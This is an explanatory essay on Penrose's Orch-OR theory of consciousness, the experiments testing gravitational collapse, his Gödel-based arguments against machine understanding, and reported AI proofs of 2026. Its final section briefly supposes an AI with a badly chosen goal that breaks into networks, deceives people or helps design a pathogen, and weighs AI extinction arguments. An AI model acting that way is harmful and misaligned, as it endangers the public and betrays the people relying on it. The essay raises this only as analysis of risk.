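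In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe how a conscious moment arises. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set its tubulins into patterns, which enter a superposition. The superposition spreads to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells. E_G grows until the superposition has lasted for the time ħ/E_G. The superposition then collapses to a single pattern, which affects whether the neurons fire. "Orchestrated" refers to the cell's organisation of this process. In their account, collapses also happen throughout ordinary matter, and they regard those as "proto-conscious" events without meaning.

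McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, sets out how they count the tubulins. They chose 25 milliseconds because a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second accompanies consciousness. They then supposed that each carbon nucleus in a tubulin is displaced by about its own radius, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. One can roughly check the result:

- The self-energy of one displaced carbon nucleus is about G times its mass squared, divided by its radius, which is 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.
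- A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules.
- Reaching 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

Hameroff and Penrose's figure is 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, as many as 20 neurons contain. They spread these over about 20,000 neurons, with one in a thousand of the tubulins in each taking part.

Penrose also needs the choice of pattern to be neither random nor computable. If it were computable, a computer could simulate the brain. Randomness would not help, because a Turing machine that tosses coins cannot reliably answer any yes-or-no question that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. The ordinary machine can work through all the possible tosses and calculate which answer is more likely. Maudlin pointed out that if mathematicians' conclusions depended on random collapses, mathematicians would disagree by chance. Penrose replied that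 he had never proposed random collapse. In his account, the non-computability lies in which of the superposed patterns remains after collapse, and possibly also in when collapse happens. He says that in ordinary matter, random disturbances from the surroundings swamp the effect, which is why laboratory measurements show only the usual probabilities.

### Can a warm brain hold a superposition?

A superposition that interacts with its surroundings soon stops behaving like one, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the electrical influence of nearby ions would destroy a superposition in a brain microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. That is about 250 billion times shorter than the 25 milliseconds Orch-OR required.

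Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had imagined an electrical disturbance in two places at once along the microtubule, whereas Orch-OR proposed tubulins in two shapes at once, with much smaller displacements. They corrected for this and for the electrical properties of the surroundings, and obtained a coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The correction is legitimate, but the time is still at least 250 times too short for Orch-OR. They reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by supposing that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

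By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had replaced the two shapes of tubulin with two states of its electric dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge. That year they suggested that microtubules vibrate at slightly different high frequencies, and that the difference between these frequencies sets the rate of conscious moments. For example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz differ by 40 cycles a second. Superpositions might then need to last only a ten-millionth of a second, less than the theory had previously required.

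Coherence would not have to last as long, but by their own formula it would have to extend across many more tubulins, which is much harder to achieve. A collapse time 250,000 times shorter needs an E_G 250,000 times larger. If each tubulin contributes as before, that means 5 × 10¹⁵ tubulins. If one in a thousand of each neuron's tubulins takes part, the superposition would have to include five billion neurons, about 6 per cent of the brain's total.

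Hameroff and Penrose cite measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group as evidence of coherence in warm microtubules. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* gives the reported duration as up to 100 microseconds. It also describes an objection by Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues, who hold that Orch-OR cannot be taken seriously until it specifies the quantum states involved, how they become entangled, and how they stay coherent for long enough. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still lists coherence in a warm, noisy brain as a key challenge for the theory. These measurements and objections concern whether the brain could use objective reduction, while other experiments address whether it happens at all.

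### The search for collapse

The direct test would be to put a fairly heavy object into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the time Penrose predicts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. By 2021 the heaviest molecules that experimenters had put into two places at once were about 20 billion times lighter. *Decoherence-free measurement of wavefunction collapse with interferometers in quantum superpositions* (2025) proposes another test of this kind, but nobody has yet observed a heavy enough object in superposition for long enough to test the prediction.

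Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked instead for radiation produced as a side effect of collapse. In Diósi's version of the theory, a random process causes collapse by constantly jostling every particle. Jostled charges emit radiation, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays. The theory has to treat the mass of each nucleus as spread over some distance R₀, because a perfectly pointlike mass would have an infinite E_G and collapse at once. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation, in proportion to 1/R₀³.

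The team placed a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under an Italian mountain that blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and collected data for about 62 days. They expected 506 events from known radioactivity in the chosen energy range and counted 576. The small excess is not convincing evidence of collapse. From these counts, the team calculated with 95 per cent probability that R₀ is more than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Penrose had suggested R₀ should be the natural quantum spread of the nucleus, which in this crystal is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. By the team's formula, that value would have produced about 140,000 events.

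The result rules out the combination of Diósi's random process with Penrose's value for R₀. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) corrects some later accounts, which reported that the experiment had ruled out gravitational collapse altogether. Three of the paper's five authors, including Diósi, had worked on the original experiment. The paper reports that the XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eight times the Gran Sasso figure. But it adds that Penrose's formula for the collapse time "was not tested at all", because the formula alone predicts no radiation.

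The consequences for Orch-OR depend on which kind of collapse it uses. If it uses Diósi's process, with an R₀ large enough to satisfy the limits, each tubulin contributes far less to E_G. McQueen reports that a group again including Diósi and Catalina Curceanu calculated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would then take 4 × 10²³ tubulins, several thousand times as many as a human brain contains. McQueen accepts that this refutes one variant of Orch-OR, but notes that Hameroff and Penrose never held that variant. In Penrose's version, collapse is instantaneous and acts backwards in time, so the particle was always fairly well localised and never received the sudden kick that would make it radiate.

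This reply is consistent, but Penrose has not given the backward-acting collapse an exact mathematical form, so there is little for an experiment to contradict. A less radical theory can also avoid the radiation. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) develops one in which gravity causes collapse without random jostling. Testing it would also require heavy superpositions.

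### Drugs, anaesthetics and ultraviolet light

In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected to Hameroff's choice of microtubules. They pointed out that the gout drug colchicine breaks microtubules down, yet patients who take it remain conscious. Penrose and Hameroff answered that very little colchicine passes from the blood into the brain, and that most microtubules in neurons are stable enough to resist it. Animals that receive the drug directly in the brain do develop a kind of dementia. The gout patients are therefore not a counterexample, but the animals' dementia is only weak support for Orch-OR, since neurons also depend on microtubules for transport. Penrose also questioned how anyone could tell whether a demented rat is conscious.

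In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and had them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. They timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over when placed on its back. Treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect compared with the variation between animals.

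Hameroff's account predicts such a delay, and the experiment is evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but it does not show that quantum effects are involved. A drug that alters the internal structure of neurons could change how they respond to isoflurane in many ordinary ways, and anaesthetics bind to dozens of proteins besides tubulin.

Work on superradiance comes closer to quantum physics. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and release it together, faster than one molecule could alone. Nathan Babcock and colleagues studied tryptophan, which absorbs ultraviolet light and is a component of tubulin. Their calculations predicted superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, and in 2024 they reported measurements that supported the prediction. Assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light they absorbed than separate tubulins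 did.

So a collective quantum effect can survive in a protein structure at ordinary temperatures, which some critics had doubted. But tryptophan normally re-emits light within a few billionths of a second, and superradiance makes this quicker. Orch-OR requires superpositions that last longer, at least a ten-millionth of a second even in its 2014 form. They must also displace atomic nuclei, because nuclei carry nearly all the mass that counts towards E_G, whereas superradiance involves excited electrons. The experiment did not look for gravitational collapse, or for any effect of the light on how neurons fire.

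### What the new physics would have to do

These experiments test how long superpositions last, whether collapse produces radiation, and what microtubules do, but not whether collapse is non-computable. Diósi's collapse is random, and a computer can simulate it, so a successful test of the formula for τ would support his proposal as much as Penrose's. Penrose compares the question with determinism, which nobody can observe directly either. Physicists test a theory's other predictions and then work out from its mathematics whether it is deterministic. They could do the same for computability, but only once there is a theory to examine.

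Chalmers doubts that such a theory would explain consciousness, even if experiments confirmed it. Penrose is sceptical of artificial intelligence partly because it is hard to see why carrying out a computation should give rise to any inner experience. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why a quantum event in a microtubule should. The new physics might explain some of our behaviour, if that behaviour turned out to be non-computable, and still leave experience as mysterious as before. Penrose conceded that he might not have come much closer to an answer, but he hoped that a revolution in physics would change the questions.

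The other difficulty comes from Gödel's reasoning. The simplest way to go beyond Turing machines is to give them an oracle, like the one in Penrose's reply to Chalmers, that decides whether any Π1-sentence is true. But the diagonal argument also applies to machines with oracles, and it applies again to machines with a stronger oracle that answers questions about the first ones. So if the argument shows that we are not Turing machines, it also shows that we are not oracle machines.

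Penrose draws this conclusion himself. He has also considered a "cautious oracle", meant to be more like an idealised mathematician. Given an arithmetic statement of any logical complexity, it correctly answers "true" or "false", reports that it cannot tell, or runs for ever. Penrose reports that Gödel's reasoning takes us beyond this device too. He wants the new physics to provide an unending ability to "stand back" from any given structure and reflect on it, but he finds it hard to imagine how a physical theory could contain such an ability. McCullough had raised a similar difficulty, that if physicists could write the theory down, people could presumably stand back from it as well.

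## Penrose on artificial intelligence and language models

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose sorted opinions about computers and awareness into four positions:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B:** Awareness comes from the physical action of the brain. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware.
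- **C:** The right physical action produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that action properly.
- **D:** Science cannot explain awareness in physical, computational or any other terms.

Penrose holds C, while the philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of B. In Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers may be perfect, yet the person understands none of them. Searle thinks a computer might likewise behave exactly as we do and be aware of nothing, so no achievement by a machine could count against B. Position C is riskier, because if the brain does something that no computer can simulate, and this affects what people do, then computers should fall short of people at some task.

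In a 2012 University of Oxford podcast, Penrose said that consciousness changes our behaviour, rejecting the idea that it "comes along as a passenger". He said that a computer could not do what we use consciousness for. He allowed that someone might build a conscious device from inanimate materials, but said it would not be a computer in today's sense.

Chalmers complained that the four positions run together three questions: what it takes to simulate our physical action, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Each question has three possible answers. Computation may be enough, or it may take physics that goes beyond computation, or even physics may not be enough. He suggested how some well-known thinkers would answer:

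| | Simulate our action | Produce awareness | Explain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett | computation | computation | computation |
| David Chalmers | computation | computation | not even physics |
| John Searle (perhaps) | computation | physics | physics |
| Roger Penrose | physics | physics | physics |
| John Eccles | not even physics | not even physics | not even physics |

Positions A, B and C are answers to the first two questions, and D is an answer only to the third, so C and D are compatible. The Gödel arguments and the progress of AI are both relevant to the first question. AI's progress provides evidence about what computers can do and much less about what they feel.

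### "Artificial cleverness"

Penrose spoke about AI at a United Nations summit in May 2018, and ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018) is a rough live transcript of the talk. He thought AI would very likely reach the level of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that takes over practised skills. A pianist playing fast does not consciously plan each finger movement, and Penrose saw no reason why a computer could not imitate that kind of control. He placed conscious understanding in the cerebrum, and compared the cerebellum to a program and the cerebrum to its programmer.

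Penrose gave proof by induction as an example of understanding. A person shows that a statement holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next, and so understands that it holds for all natural numbers. He said a computer cannot understand infinity in this way. But induction is one of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and a computer can carry out such proofs, so he must mean that it does not understand why they work.

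When the moderator asked what was wrong with the term "artificial intelligence", Penrose answered that, as people normally use the words, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. A device without awareness is therefore not really intelligent, and he preferred the term "artificial cleverness". This is a point about words rather than a prediction about what machines will do, so a computer could prove every theorem that people can and still count as merely clever. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, share his doubts about conscious machines but hold that a system could be intelligent and feel nothing, because intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience.

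In September 2019 he made the stronger claim again in a talk in Oxford, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (Penrose, 2019). The abstract describes a common view that computers may soon exceed the mental capacities of any human being. He opposed this view with examples from chess and mathematics, which he took to show that conscious understanding is essentially different from computation.

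The following year, Penrose told an interviewer that he had twice taken part in Turing's imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer. *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020) reports that he found the computer hopeless. When he wrote that he believed they had met before, it could not give a sensible reply. His criticism of those programs was fair, but it was not evidence of what later programs could do.

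### The locked chess position

Penrose also told Fink about chess positions in which people do better than computers, because they can step back and see a proof that the game is a draw. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which promotes research on his ideas about consciousness, publicised one such position. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, normally an overwhelming advantage. But the pawns block one another and shut in Black's king, queen and rooks, so Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never attack White's pawns, which are all on light squares. White can keep moving the king between light squares until the fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw, as long as White does not capture a rook, which would let the black queen out.

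A person can work this out in a few minutes. A conventional chess engine looks ahead move by move and scores the positions it reaches, largely by the pieces left on the board, so it rates Black as winning. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, note that many advanced engines still struggle to assess certain positions that experts find fairly easy, which they attribute to the engines' narrow design. In 2023, Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined versions of the program AlphaZero that played in different styles. The combined system solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including Penrose positions.

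Chess cannot show that understanding is non-computable. The game has a finite number of positions, so some program correctly labels each one as a win, a loss or a draw. The locked position shows only that one family of programs lacks a shortcut that people have.

### His most recent remarks

In 2024 Penrose talked with Zina Jarrahi Cinker at the XPANSE event about why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics. The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) posted the video, *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, in November 2026, but the conversation took place two years before that autumn's AI results.

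Penrose gave an interview to the YouTube channel mk_thisisit in 2025. The details are uncertain because TubeGraph, a video summary site, does not always separate his words from the host's. By its account, he repeated that computers will never be conscious and compared AI to mathematics students who cleverly reproduce what they have learned without understanding it. He conceded that AI can do many tasks better than people. According to a second TubeGraph summary, he draws on Gödel to argue that people can go beyond a set of rules because they understand why the rules are true, while AI cannot because it does not know that they are true.

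Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* quotes Penrose as saying that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". The article takes this to mean that a machine would have to develop ideas of its own. If so, Penrose set a test that AI systems soon did rather well on. But he may have meant that the builders would need new ideas, such as a different physics, which would fit better with his other statements.

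Penrose does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI proofs of 2026, and he has said little about language models in particular.

### The proofs of 2026

In June 2026 the best mathematicians could still be said to be ahead of AI. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the top model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems the models had not seen before. This changed quickly, and De Toffoli and Duede recount the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and which many mathematicians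 regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics.

These results do not refute the Gödel arguments. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1-sentence, so it is the kind of statement Penrose was writing about, but he never claimed that any particular Π1-sentence was impossible for a computer to prove. His first argument is about everything mathematicians could establish in principle, so any finite list of machine successes is compatible with its conclusion.

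The successes do count against another thing Penrose believed. If mathematical understanding depends on awareness, and computers cannot do what awareness makes possible, one would expect machines to calculate well but fail at problems that need deep new ideas. Yet a system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Either that system was aware, which Penrose would deny, or a machine can do mathematics of that depth without awareness.

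Penrose could answer that the awareness was in the people whose work the system had learned from. This answer has some merit, and the Navier–Stokes announcement set off a heated dispute about how much credit belonged to human mathematicians. But human mathematicians also learn from earlier work, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the system to learn from.

How these systems work also matters for the first argument. Neural networks were among the programs Chalmers had in mind when he objected that not every program breaks down into axioms and rules. Penrose himself said in 2018 that people can set up a network to improve its own performance without knowing what it is really doing. Such networks now produce advanced mathematics, so they resemble the program in Putnam's telephone book, although they make mistakes and Putnam's program was sound. They also don't directly answer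 Penrose's point about evolution, since developers can train a network on mathematics. Still, such a program seems less implausible now than it did in 1994.

### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede think the AI "proofs" have provided no insight. For most of history, they argue, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, and a proof let other mathematicians grasp those ideas and check the argument for themselves. A fully formal proof spells out every inference, and a computer can check it without anybody understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede want to keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and that give them insight.

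This is a serious point about what mathematicians want, but it does not help Penrose. His argument depends on understanding being necessary for reaching such results. If AI reached them without anyone understanding anything along the way, understanding was not necessary. The objection would support him only if the theorems were in doubt, and a correct formal derivation establishes a theorem whether or not it helps anyone understand it. Mathematicians may also study the AI proofs and find ideas in them, in which case the objection would no longer apply.

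In 2024 the philosopher Theodor Nenu suggested testing machines directly for understanding, using Peter Millican's Tutoring Test, a variant of the Turing test in which a program has to help people understand an advanced academic subject. Nenu's chosen subject is mathematical logic, including Gödel's theorems. He argues that a chatbot that could keep up such tutoring through long conversations with experts would genuinely understand the theorems. Its success, he says, would show that the Lucas–Penrose argument is flawed, even if nobody had found the exact mistake.

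Someone who holds position B would not accept this, since for Searle even perfect tutoring could come from a rulebook. Penrose would find it harder to reject, because he says that understanding affects what people can do, and explaining a hard proof to a confused student in several different ways is a good example. His comparison with students who merely repeat their lessons works only as long as the machine fails under questioning. But even a chatbot that passed would not refute the Gödel arguments, since it could explain Gödel's theorem perfectly and still be subject to it.

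### A theorem about trusted systems

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Lucas and Penrose had established something true but much weaker than Penrose wanted. He thought the real issue was whether others can know the program a machine follows. He saw no barrier to a digital computer passing the Turing test.

Panigrahy and Sharan have since proved a precise result of this weaker kind, that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A human-level reasoner can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

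Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. In the simplest case A always gives some answer, and we can write a program P that does the following:

1. P asks A whether P always halts.
2. If A answers yes, P runs for ever.
3. If A answers anything else, P stops.

If A output yes, it would be wrong, so an accurate A does not output yes, and P therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that P halts, but A can never output that answer. The full proof also covers systems that may themselves run for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and prove a similar limit for systems that output well-calibrated probabilities.

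Unlike Penrose, they do not claim that people surpass every machine. The person beats A only by assuming that A is accurate, and a second machine that started from the same assumption could prove the same thing. Their standard for human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a system that fails on a single artificial program does not meet it. Such a system could still outdo every mathematician on the problems mathematicians care about. The theorem applies only to accurate systems, so it does not limit current ones, which are occasionally wrong.

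### Danger from machines

Penrose has said little about danger from AI, and he is not worried about machines taking over. He told Fink that he doubted machines would ever reach general intelligence, and that experts kept postponing the date. His concern was "that people will believe machines actually understand things". According to TubeGraph, he said in 2025 that the greatest risk is people thinking that machines are conscious, and that the risk would be greater still if they were. At the 2018 summit he had said that one would have to ask a conscious computer's permission before switching it off, and that it was just as well no such devices existed.

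Penrose had encountered predictions of superhuman machines long before language models. In the 2012 podcast he recalled a broadcast in which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin imagined two computers that could exchange more information in the time it takes to walk across a room than the human race had ever communicated. Penrose saw the logic of this if people are computers, but he rejected that premise. The broadcast helped prompt him to write *The Emperor's New Mind*.

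The same reasoning can be used against some arguments that AI could cause human extinction. One such argument is that computers will overtake people at everything, including the research needed to build better computers, leaving us with no lasting advantage. If Penrose is right, some of that work may require understanding that computers cannot have. His view also rules out the possibility that a computer might harm people because it consciously resents them.

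Other arguments depend only on capable behaviour. A system with a badly chosen goal could break into computer networks, deceive people or help to design a pathogen without being aware of anything, just as a chess engine wins without being aware of the game. Nick Bostrom, whom Panigrahy and Sharan quote, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Because this definition is based on performance and allows exceptions, a machine that could never establish its own Gödel sentence might still meet it, and being able to prove that sentence would give people little protection against the machine.

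The limit Penrose claims for computers would offer protection only if some ability that matters in such a conflict, like strategy or invention, required non-computable understanding. He does not identify one in his arguments. His main example has always been mathematics, where computers have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations.
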